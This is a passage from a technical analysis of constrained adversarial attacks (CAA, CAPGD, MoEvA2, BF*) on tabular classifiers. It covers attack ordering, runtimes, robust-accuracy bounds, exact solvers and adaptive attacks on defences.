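The same reasoning gives a rule for ordering any two attacks. Suppose that attack A takes time a on the full set of rows and breaks a share p, while attack B takes time b and breaks a share q. Ignoring overhead, the total times are

- A first: a + (1 − p) · b
- B first: b + (1 − q) · a

Attack A should go first if p · b > q · a, or equivalently if p/a > q/b, which means that the attack that breaks more rows per second should go first. This holds even if both attacks tend to break the same rows, because the second attack has to run on every row that survives the first, whether or not it succeeds. With three or more attacks, the overlap matters because the success rate of a later attack depends on which rows the earlier ones removed.

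On the TabTransformer phishing model, CAPGD breaks 88% of the rows in 1 second and MoEvA2 breaks 81% in 75 seconds. Running CAPGD first takes about 10 seconds in total, compared with just over 75 for the reverse order. CAPGD has the higher rate on all 15 models outside the botnet data. On three of the botnet models, MoEvA2 should go first because CAPGD breaks nothing, but running CAPGD first adds at most 7 seconds. On the other two, neither attack succeeds, so the order makes no difference.

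The order of the two attacks changes the running time but not which rows CAA succeeds on, provided that each attack always gives the same result on a given row. When both attacks would succeed on a row, the order also determines which altered version CAA saves, and this could change the results if a user tries the saved rows on another model.

### The published times

The next table compares the model's predicted times, excluding overhead, with the times that Simonetto and colleagues measured. All times are in seconds and cover the whole set of attacked rows.

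| Dataset | Model | Survive CAPGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA, predicted | CAA, measured | BF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 12% | 1 | 75 | 10 | 17 | 33 |
| URL | RLN | 13% | 1 | 74 | 11 | 19 | 27 |
| URL | VIME | 61% | 2 | 70 | 45 | 51 | 32 |
| URL | STG | 78% | 2 | 90 | 72 | 73 | 58 |
| URL | TabNet | 21% | 8 | 165 | 42 | 58 | 444 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 39% | 5 | 124 | 53 | 83 | 154 |
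| LCLD | RLN | 0.3% | 1 | 50 | 1 | 10 | 147 |
| LCLD | VIME | 4% | 1 | 49 | 3 | 13 | 149 |
| LCLD | STG | 84% | 3 | 60 | 53 | 57 | 191 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 9% | 4 | 68 | 10 | 23 | 754 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 100% | 4 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 371 |
| CTU | RLN | 100% | 9 | 98 | 107 | 112 | 12 |
| CTU | VIME | 100% | 4 | 107 | 111 | 116 | 924 |
| CTU | STG | 100% | 5 | 105 | 110 | 119 | 548 |
| CTU | TabNet | 100% | 7 | 157 | 164 | 182 | 816 |
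| WIDS | TabTransformer | 64% | 3 | 65 | 44 | 49 | 440 |
| WIDS | RLN | 80% | 3 | 52 | 44 | 49 | 2,520 |
| WIDS | VIME | 71% | 2 | 48 | 36 | 41 | 1,406 |
| WIDS | STG | 84% | 3 | 64 | 57 | 59 | 1,888 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 13% | 5 | 77 | 15 | 25 | 10,472 |

The speed-up of up to five times reported in the CAA paper's abstract comes from the RLN credit model, where the time fell from 50 seconds to 10. The median speed-up is only about 1.3 times. CAA was more than twice as fast as MoEvA2 only on the seven models where CAPGD left 21% or fewer of the rows for MoEvA2 to attack. On two others, the STG credit model and the RLN intensive-care model, CAA saved 3 seconds, about as much as the times vary between seeds.

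CAA was 8% to 16% slower than MoEvA2 on all five botnet models. CAPGD finds no successful attacks on these models, so MoEvA2 still has to search every row and the time spent running CAPGD is wasted. Without the botnet data, the total time saving would be 45% instead of 25%.

CAA's speedup over BF* can be even larger, such as 418 times on the TabNet intensive-care model. BF* finished before CAA on three models but lowered their accuracy by at most 0.3 points. BF* left a lower robust accuracy than CAA only on the STG credit model, where it took 3.4 times as long as CAA.

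Under the same runtime model, adding BF* to CAA as a third attack would take about two hours over the 20 models instead of almost six, because BF* would run only on rows where the first two attacks had failed. This assumes BF* takes equally long on every row, and the true figure is higher if it spends longer on hard ones. Even two hours is a long time for five extra inputs.

### Why CAA takes longer than predicted

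CAA took longer than predicted on every model, by a median of 8 seconds. On the RLN credit model, it took 10 seconds, compared with a predicted time of about 1 second.

One likely cause is that part of MoEvA2's running time is fixed, such as the time it takes to start its parallel processes. If F is the fixed part of M, only the rest shrinks when there are fewer rows, so the prediction is too low by (1 − s) · F. The gap should therefore be largest where CAPGD breaks the most rows. The results outside the botnet data roughly fit this. The gap was 7 to 16 seconds on the seven models with the fewest surviving rows, and 1 to 5 seconds on the four where about 80% of the rows survived.

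Idle processor cores probably add to the gap. MoEvA2 runs 32 parallel jobs by default in TabularBench, and the experiments used 32 cores. Suppose each core searches 20 rows one after another, at 2.5 seconds per row, so that 640 rows take 50 seconds. If CAPGD leaves only two rows for MoEvA2, 30 cores are idle and the search takes 2.5 seconds instead of the 0.16 seconds that the cost model predicts.

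Neither cause explains the gaps of 5 to 18 seconds on the botnet data, because MoEvA2 attacks the same rows there with or without CAPGD. Checking 360 rules on 756 features may take some of that time. But in the 2023 timings by Simonetto and colleagues, CAA took slightly less time on each of three botnet models than its three attacks did when run separately. The 2024 overhead therefore probably comes from the newer code or how it was run, and a better implementation might remove it.

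The TabTransformer credit model is harder to explain. Its gap of 30 seconds is by far the largest, and a fixed overhead big enough to cause it would take up about 40% of MoEvA2's time on that model. The 2023 version fits much better. With 57% of the loans left for MoEvA2, the predicted time is 74 seconds, and CAA took 73.

The 2023 version also achieved a larger speed-up than either paper highlights. On the RLN credit model, CAA was almost ten times faster than MoEvA2, taking 5.5 seconds instead of 54.

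### Defended models

Adversarial training removes most of the time saving. Simonetto and colleagues timed the three-attack version on nine models with and without this defence, and the table gives the times in seconds for MoEvA2 alone and then for CAA:

| Dataset | Model | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 77 → 14 | 73 → 62 |
| URL | RLN | 77 → 16 | 79 → 67 |
| URL | VIME | 76 → 44 | 75 → 62 |
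| LCLD | TabTransformer | 126 → 73 | 129 → 126 |
| LCLD | RLN | 54 → 6 | 59 → 52 |
| LCLD | VIME | 52 → 11 | 53 → 19 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 105 → 116 | 105 → 116 |
| CTU | RLN | 103 → 115 | 102 → 114 |
| CTU | VIME | 112 → 117 | 112 → 120 |

In total, CAA saved 35% of MoEvA2's time on the undefended models and 6% on the defended ones. The saving was smaller on defended models because more of their rows survive the gradient attacks and go on to the slow search. On the defended TabTransformer credit model, 98% of the loans survived C-PGD, the first attack in the 2023 sequence, so CAA could save almost no time. The exception was the defended VIME credit model, where only 39% of the loans survived C-PGD and CAA took 37% of MoEvA2's time.

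CAPGD therefore saves the least time on the models that researchers most want to test. Anyone evaluating a new defence should allow enough time to run MoEvA2 on every row, without relying on CAPGD to shorten the run.

Djilani and colleagues also ran CAPGD first on tabular foundation models because it is fast. On the phishing data, however, CAPGD failed on 86% of the rows that TabICL had classified correctly, so running it first can't have saved more than 14% of the evolutionary search time.

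### What seconds on one cluster leave out

Simonetto and colleagues ran the experiments on one computing node, using 32 AMD Epyc 7H12 cores and 64 GB of memory. They list no graphics processor. A graphics processor would speed up the neural network's calculations in both attacks, but not necessarily MoEvA2's sorting and crossover, so the ratio between the two attacks' running times could change a lot.

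The times also cover different numbers of rows, so comparing the totals doesn't show which dataset takes longer to attack per row. The CTU test set contains about 400 botnet examples and the URL test set about 1,430 phishing addresses. If the experiments used all of them, MoEvA2 took about a quarter of a second per row on the TabTransformer botnet model but less than 0.06 seconds on the phishing model.

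Ben-Tov and colleagues timed *CaFA* differently, attacking 500 rows one at a time and reporting the average time per adversarial example. A program that processes many rows together can spread its start-up time over all of them and use more cores at once, so dividing CAA's total times by the number of rows wouldn't give a comparable figure.

For a large model, the number of evaluations may be a better guide than either kind of timing, since MoEvA2 needs hundreds of times as many per row as CAPGD. If each evaluation is slow, or the tester pays for it, the fixed overhead hardly matters, and the total time or bill falls almost in proportion to the number of rows left for MoEvA2. CAPGD's time also matters less when MoEvA2 searches more thoroughly. On the TabTransformer credit model, MoEvA2 took 3.4 times as long with a population ten times as large, while CAPGD's time doesn't depend on the population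 size.

### When to skip CAPGD

A tester has to skip CAPGD on random forests, and skipping it can also make sense when the rules contain equations like those in the botnet data.

If it's unclear whether running CAPGD first would save time, a small trial can settle the question. If CAPGD breaks none of 100 randomly chosen rows, its true success rate is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% or more would give no successes less than 5% of the time. A rate below 3% is under the break-even point even without overhead, so running CAPGD on the remaining rows would probably take more time than it saved.

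For a single evaluation, it is usually better to run CAPGD first, even if it might not save time. In the 2024 experiments, it added at most 25 seconds to the total, on the TabNet botnet model, and it sometimes breaks rows that MoEvA2 misses. The added time matters more when the attack runs thousands of times, for example inside a training loop.

Stopping MoEvA2 as soon as it finds a valid adversarial example might save more time than running CAPGD first. The published times suggest that MoEvA2 doesn't stop early, because it took longer on the TabNet botnet model than on any other botnet model, even though it succeeded on every row. In the 2021 test on a credit network, most of the successes came within 12 generations, and stopping at the first success would have cut the average from 100 generations per loan to about 20 at most.

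## How close CAA comes to the strongest possible attacker

At its default settings, CAA comes close to the true robust accuracy on some models but overestimates it by nearly 100 percentage points on others. For example, the RLN botnet model keeps 94.0% accuracy under CAA, although valid adversarial examples exist for practically every row. An evaluator can catch many of these errors without knowing the true value by looking for patterns in the scores that a worst-case adversary could not produce.

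### Larger allowed distances

True robust accuracy can't rise with ε, because raising ε only adds rows for the attacker to choose from. Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA at four distances on all 20 models, and on these five the score rose between ε = 1 and ε = 5:

| Model | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
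| LCLD, VIME | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| LCLD, RLN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

Except for RLN's, these rises are much larger than the variation between seeds. The paper mentions only that a larger ε lowers the score on 16 of the 20 models. That count matches a comparison of ε = 0.5 with ε = 5, which leaves out the low point between them.

Out of 1,000 bad loans, the STG credit model still catches 489 after CAA at ε = 5, but only 385 after CAA at ε = 1. Any adversarial example allowed at ε = 1 is also allowed at ε = 5, so no more than 385 loans can be robust at ε = 5, and CAA missed valid adversarial examples for at least 104 of the 489. The better estimate at ε = 5 is therefore 38.5%. More generally, an evaluator can replace any score with the lowest one from a run at the same or a smaller distance and still have a valid upper bound.

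Combining the runs loan by loan could tighten the bound further, because the two runs may have succeeded on different loans. The model classifies 664 of the 1,000 loans correctly before any attack, 489 after one run and 385 after the other. So between 210 (489 + 385 − 664) and 385 loans withstood both runs. This would put the combined bound between 21.0% and 38.5%, but the published totals aren't enough to give a narrower range.

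CAPGD is the likely cause of these rises. MoEvA2 minimises distance whatever ε is, so ε matters mainly in the final check. The botnet data fit this explanation, because CAPGD never succeeds there and the VIME model's score is 34.0% at both ε = 1 and ε = 5. CAPGD scales its first step to 2ε, so at ε = 5 the step size is 10, more than the largest possible distance in the credit data (6.9). Its random starting point is also a problem, because a change of length 5 spread evenly over 47 columns moves each one by about 73% of its range, and few rows would still obey the rules after that. Running CAPGD at several smaller distances as well would add only about 20 gradient calculations per row for each distance.

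A model's score can be far too high even if it never rises with distance. The RLN botnet model scores 95.2%, 94.0%, 94.0% and 94.0% at the four distances. The attack had run out of search time, but Simonetto and colleagues conclude from curves like this that distance has little effect on the botnet models.

### More search

If CAA had already found nearly everything, extra computing time would change little. Simonetto and colleagues tested this by varying the number of MoEvA2 generations from 50 to 1,000, with ε fixed at 0.5. These are some of the scores:

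| Model | 50 | 100 (default) | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU, RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| CTU, VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| URL, VIME | 53.8 | 49.5 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
| URL, STG | 64.5 | 58.0 | 48.2 | 43.7 |
| URL, TabNet | 14.0 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| WIDS, RLN | 61.7 | 60.9 | 60.2 | 56.7 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 10.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 10.5 |

According to the paper's appendix, more search helps on only 4 of the 20 models. But its table shows that going from 100 to 1,000 generations lowered the score on 13 models, raised it on 3 and left 4 unchanged. The four models in the text are the ones whose scores fell by more than 14 points. This excludes TabNet on the phishing data, where the longer search succeeded on almost every row that had survived the default attack.

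The average score across all 20 models falls from 37.7% to 27.6%. Two-thirds of that fall comes from the botnet models, and the median fall is only 2 points.

An attack can appear to have converged when it needs more generations. On the RLN botnet model, doubling the generations from 50 to 100 lowers robust accuracy by less than 2 points, but doubling them again lowers it by 70. A row counts as broken only when the model's score for it crosses the decision threshold, so the search can progress steadily for many generations without breaking any rows. Recording the lowest model score among each row's valid candidates is a safer way to check for convergence. If that score is still falling when the search ends, the search needs more time.

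Simonetto and colleagues had seen exactly this in the MoEvA2 study published in 2022. In a trial run against a different botnet network, the model's score fell slowly over 100 generations but didn't reach the threshold. They raised the budget to 1,000 generations for the botnet data, and their later measurements supported the choice:

| Generations | Success rate on the botnet network |
|---|---|
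| 100 | 12.92% |
| 500 | 99.48% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

They also set the distance ε to 4 for this dataset. That choice seems to have mattered much less, since they report similar results at every ε from 0.5 to 8.

The CAA paper then went back to 100 generations for all four datasets. It says its settings follow the recommendations in the original papers, but the original study used 1,000 generations for the botnet data. With 1,000 generations, neither the RLN nor the VIME botnet model would have looked robust at all.

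The search budget can also change the verdict on a defence. In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 by itself with different numbers of generations and offspring per generation. These are the results for the RLN botnet model:

| Generations × offspring | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 96.4 | 97.2 |
| 100 × 100 | 94.0 | 97.1 |
| 200 × 100 | 24.1 | 96.9 |
| 200 × 200 | 1.0 | 96.8 |

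Adversarial training appears to add 3 points of accuracy at the default attack budget, but it adds almost 96 at four times that budget. The same paper calls the undefended RLN model "completely robust" on this dataset. The defended model's accuracy could also collapse at some larger budget, since the undefended model's accuracy barely changed at first. On the phishing data, quadrupling the budget lowered the defended RLN model's accuracy from 56.3% to 40.3%, so part of the defence's apparent benefit at the default budget came from the attack stopping its search too early.

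On the credit data, MoEvA2 looked weaker when it had a larger search budget. Between the default and the largest budget, the undefended RLN model's score under attack rose from 0.6% to 7.6%, and the VIME model's rose from 26.9% to 33.2%. This is probably because MoEvA2 can drop a successful adversarial example from its population before the search ends. If the program saved every valid adversarial example as soon as it appeared, a longer run with the same seed could never do worse than a shorter one.

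Extra gradient iterations lower a model's accuracy under CAA by only a few points. This shows that CAPGD, the gradient part of CAA, can find few more adversarial examples, but not that CAA as a whole is near its limit. On the VIME phishing model, accuracy levels off at about 46% with more gradient iterations but falls to 28.5% with a longer evolutionary search.

Differences between seeds are another warning sign, because the true value doesn't depend on the random seed. If one seed breaks a row and another doesn't, the second run missed an attack that works. At the default budget, the VIME botnet model's score has a 95% interval of ±4.7 points, by far the widest of the 20. But agreement between seeds is weak evidence that a score is accurate, since the RLN botnet model's interval was only ±0.2 points when its score was 94 points too high.

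### The tightest published bounds

Together, these runs give one bound for each model, which is the lowest score that Simonetto and colleagues (2024) report from any attack at ε = 0.5 or less. The next table compares this bound with the default CAA score at ε = 0.5.

| Dataset | Model | CAA, default | Lowest published | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 8.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
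| URL | RLN | 10.8 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| URL | VIME | 49.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| URL | STG | 58.0 | 43.7 | 14.3 |
| URL | TabNet | 11.0 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 7.9 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| LCLD | RLN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| LCLD | VIME | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| LCLD | STG | 53.6 | 53.0 | 0.6 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.1 | 0.2 |
| CTU | RLN | 94.0 | 0.0 | 94.0 |
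| CTU | VIME | 40.8 | 0.2 | 40.6 |
| CTU | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0 |
| CTU | TabNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 45.9 | 41.2 | 4.7 |
| WIDS | RLN | 60.9 | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| WIDS | VIME | 50.3 | 47.7 | 2.6 |
| WIDS | STG | 63.8 | 61.6 | 2.2 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 5.3 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

There is decent evidence that CAA comes close to the strongest possible attacker. On 14 of the 20 models, its default score is within 5 points of the best published bound. Robust accuracy can't fall below zero, so a low score must be close to the true value. On 11 models the lowest published score is under 8%, so even the strongest possible attacker could lower it by less than 8 points.

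On the other nine models, the lowest published scores range from 28.5% to 95.3%. Each model's true score against the strongest possible attacker could be anywhere from zero up to its lowest published score. For seven of the nine, the default score was within 5 points of the lowest published one, but this shows only that running the same two attacks for longer didn't lower the score much.

A stable score can still be slightly too high. For the STG credit model at ε = 0.5, CAA's score stays between 53.4% and 54.5% under every published gradient and search budget, yet BF* reached 53.0%.

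The overlap between CAPGD and MoEvA2 gives too low an estimate of how many breakable inputs both attacks missed. CAPGD broke 6,732 inputs, MoEvA2 broke 7,562, and 6,252 of these were the same. If the attacks succeeded independently, the total number of breakable inputs would be about 6,732 × 7,562 / 6,252 = 8,143, only about 100 more than the two attacks found together. But the RLN botnet model alone had over 380 breakable inputs that CAA missed. The estimate is too low because both attacks tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. For the same reason, it isn't very reassuring that BF* added so little to CAA.

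The authors call CAA a "minimal test", which fits these results well. A low score shows that a model is weak, but a model that scores high is still worth testing with stronger attacks.

### Scores that never move

The STG botnet model scores 95.3% before and after the attack in every published run that varies the distance, gradient iterations or generations. The model may be robust, or both attacks may be failing. Either would produce the same result, so repeating the attack with more seeds can't show which is true.

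At ε = 5, CAA lowered the TabTransformer botnet model's accuracy from 95.3% to 86.5%, although this model had initially looked just as solid. According to the precision and recall figures in TabularBench, from Simonetto and colleagues, both models detect 388 of the 407 botnet examples and raise 7 false alarms. Perhaps both have learned the same simple traffic pattern, which is hard for an attacker to change. Simonetto and colleagues varied the distance and the number of generations separately, so an obvious next experiment is to raise both together.

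Several cheaper checks could also help:

- The evaluator can look at whether the model's score for the altered rows changes at all during the search. If it stays at exactly 1, MoEvA2 has nothing to follow and its failure says little.
- STG learns which features to use by opening and closing gates. If every open gate belonged to a feature the attacker can't change, the model would be robust at any distance, and reading off the gates would prove it.
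- The evaluator can copy the changeable features of a harmless connection into a botnet row and test the result. The MoEvA2 study points out that with a large enough ε, even an ordinary row from the other class counts as an adversarial example.
- The evaluator can plant a known weakness, in the spirit of *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. This means choosing a valid altered version of each row, retraining the last layer of the model to misclassify it, and checking that CAA finds a success.

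Only the gates could prove robustness. The other checks can expose a failed search, or make one less likely.

### Exact solvers and certified bounds

To settle the matter for a surviving row, an evaluator can ask a solver whether any valid adversarial example exists. Mixed-integer programming does this for networks built from ReLU neurons, which output r = max(0, a) for an input a. If a is known to lie between l (below zero) and u (above zero), the following conditions describe the neuron exactly:

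r ≥ 0, r ≥ a, r ≤ u·z, r ≤ a − l(1 − z), where z is 0 or 1

Setting z to 1 forces r = a, and setting it to 0 forces r = 0. The solver combines these conditions across the whole network with the rules of the data, the distance limit and the requirement that the model predicts the wrong class. It then finds a row that meets all of them, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

The made-up loan model from the MoEvA2 worked example is simple enough to solve by hand. Its score is 0.3 + 0.7 × amount − 0.6 × open accounts, on rescaled features. For the original $32,000 loan with 6 open accounts, an attacker has to lower the score by more than 0.18, from 0.68 to below 0.5.

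If open accounts could take any value, the shortest change that reaches the threshold would have length 0.18 / √(0.7² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.195. With whole numbers of accounts, the best choice is to add three, which brings the shortest distance to about 0.198. The answer therefore depends on ε:

| ε | Ignoring the whole-number rule | With the whole-number rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.190 | No adversarial example exists | No adversarial example exists |
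| 0.196 | One exists | None exists |
| 0.200 | One exists | One exists, such as $26,800 with 9 open accounts |

The middle column is an example of a certified bound. Dropping a rule gives the attacker more freedom, so if no adversarial example exists even then, the model is certainly robust on that row. Verification tools for image models likewise approximate the network with simpler functions that are guaranteed to bound its true outputs, which is faster than solving it exactly. Such a tool could ignore the rules of tabular data and still give a valid lower bound on robust accuracy, while CAA gives the upper bound.

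The bound may be useless where the rules provide most of the protection, as the row for ε = 0.196 shows on a small scale. In the MoEvA2 study, ordinary PGD fooled the botnet network on 100% of rows when it ignored the rules. No certificate that also ignored the rules could have covered any of those rows at that distance, even if the rules had made the network completely safe.

An exact solver can handle many of the rules directly, including whole-number requirements, "or" conditions and linear equations. The 34 non-linear botnet rules, which limit the average packet size, become linear when both sides are multiplied by the number of packets. As long as there is at least one packet, bytes / packets ≤ 1,500 is the same as bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets. The instalment formula in the credit data is harder, but if the interest rate is fixed, it reduces to one linear equation for each of the two loan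 terms.

The architecture is a bigger obstacle. The two networks in the MoEvA2 study have only 112 and 160 hidden neurons, so if those are ReLU neurons, an exact check might well be feasible. RLN is close to an ordinary network with most of its connections removed, and so is an STG model once its gates are fixed. TabTransformer's attention layers multiply variables together, so they don't fit the same encoding. Random forests can be encoded this way because each tree divides the data into a finite number of boxes.

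CAA would be useful as the first stage of such a check, for the same reason that CAPGD is useful before MoEvA2. Suppose CAA fails to break 100 of 1,000 rows, and the solver then breaks 40 of those, proves 50 robust and runs out of time on 10. True robust accuracy is then between 5% and 6%.

None of the CAA papers uses a solver in this way. The solver that repaired PGD's rows in the MoEvA2 study used only the rules, not the network, so its failure to produce a valid adversarial example was not evidence that none existed. *CaFA*'s solver also works without the network and has the same limitation.

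### Graph search with a guarantee

BF* is based on a graph search by Kulynych and colleagues that, in its original form, can provably find the lowest-cost adversarial example. At each step, that search explores the row for which the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost is lowest. If the estimate is never too high, the first adversarial example it selects has the lowest cost of any in the graph. If that cost exceeds the attacker's budget, the graph contains no adversarial example within budget.

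It is hard to find an estimate that is never too high but still useful. For a linear model, the distance to the decision boundary works, and in the loan example it is 0.195. For a deep network, this distance is roughly what the evaluator was trying to find. An estimate of zero is never too high, but then the search has to explore every row that needs a smaller change first. With nine changeable features and 150 possible values for each, there are about 4 × 10¹⁹ rows.

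In the CAA experiments, BF* could miss adversarial examples because Simonetto and colleagues stopped it after 100 iterations, and even a complete search would have skipped the values between its 150 bins. Its results are therefore very weak evidence of how many adversarial examples remain.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

CAA uses the same procedure on every model, so a defence can interfere with the procedure without making the model safer. For example, a developer could round the model's output to 0 or 1. This wouldn't change the model's decisions or its true robust accuracy. But CAPGD would get a gradient of zero, and MoEvA2 would get the same output for a row that is almost accepted as for one that is far from being accepted. The robust accuracy measured with CAA would rise sharply. An attacker who knew about the rounding would remove it, or attack a copy of the model and try the altered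 rows on the original.

A defence in the MoEvA2 study raises the same concern less obviously. Simonetto and colleagues added new features to the data, each set to 1 if exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and to 0 otherwise. They also added a rule that the new features must match this definition, and retrained the networks. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the credit network and from 100% to zero on the botnet network. The researchers judged the defence as effective as adversarial retraining.

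Some of that protection probably comes from making the search harder. When a mutation pushes one of the two original features past its average, the row becomes invalid unless another mutation also flips the new feature. An adapted attack would leave the new features out of the search and calculate them from the others before querying the model. The published learning curve on the credit data also suggests that the defense slows the search, since MoEvA2 needed about 100 generations to reach a success rate of 84% on the defended networks, compared with 12 on the undefended one. The retrained networks may also be more robust in their own right, but measuring how much would require the adapted attack.

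TabularBench considers only defences based on adversarial training, because adaptive attacks have defeated the alternatives. This is sensible for its own models, but its public leaderboard also invites new defences and tests them with CAA by default, although a fixed attack is least reliable against new defences.

In research on image classifiers, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences in 2020, although the defences' inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Since AutoAttack's release, AutoAE has also lowered the best known robust accuracy of many defences on the RobustBench leaderboard, which lists that figure separately from the AutoAttack result. Far fewer researchers have tried to beat CAA than AutoAttack.

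Sheatsley and colleagues attacked tabular models under logical rules learned from the data. They succeeded on at most 60.0% of rows and concluded that such rules make models more robust. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% under the same kind of rules, using a gradient attack that scales each step to the feature's range, rounds integer features as it goes, and switches categories outright. Much of the apparent protection had therefore come from using a weaker attack.

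The same attack could be tried on the rows that survive CAA, though it limits changes differently. Ben-Tov and colleagues let each numerical feature move by at most a thirtieth of its range, and category switches don't count towards that limit. To lower a CAA score, an altered row would still have to satisfy the expert's rules and CAA's limit on L2 distance.
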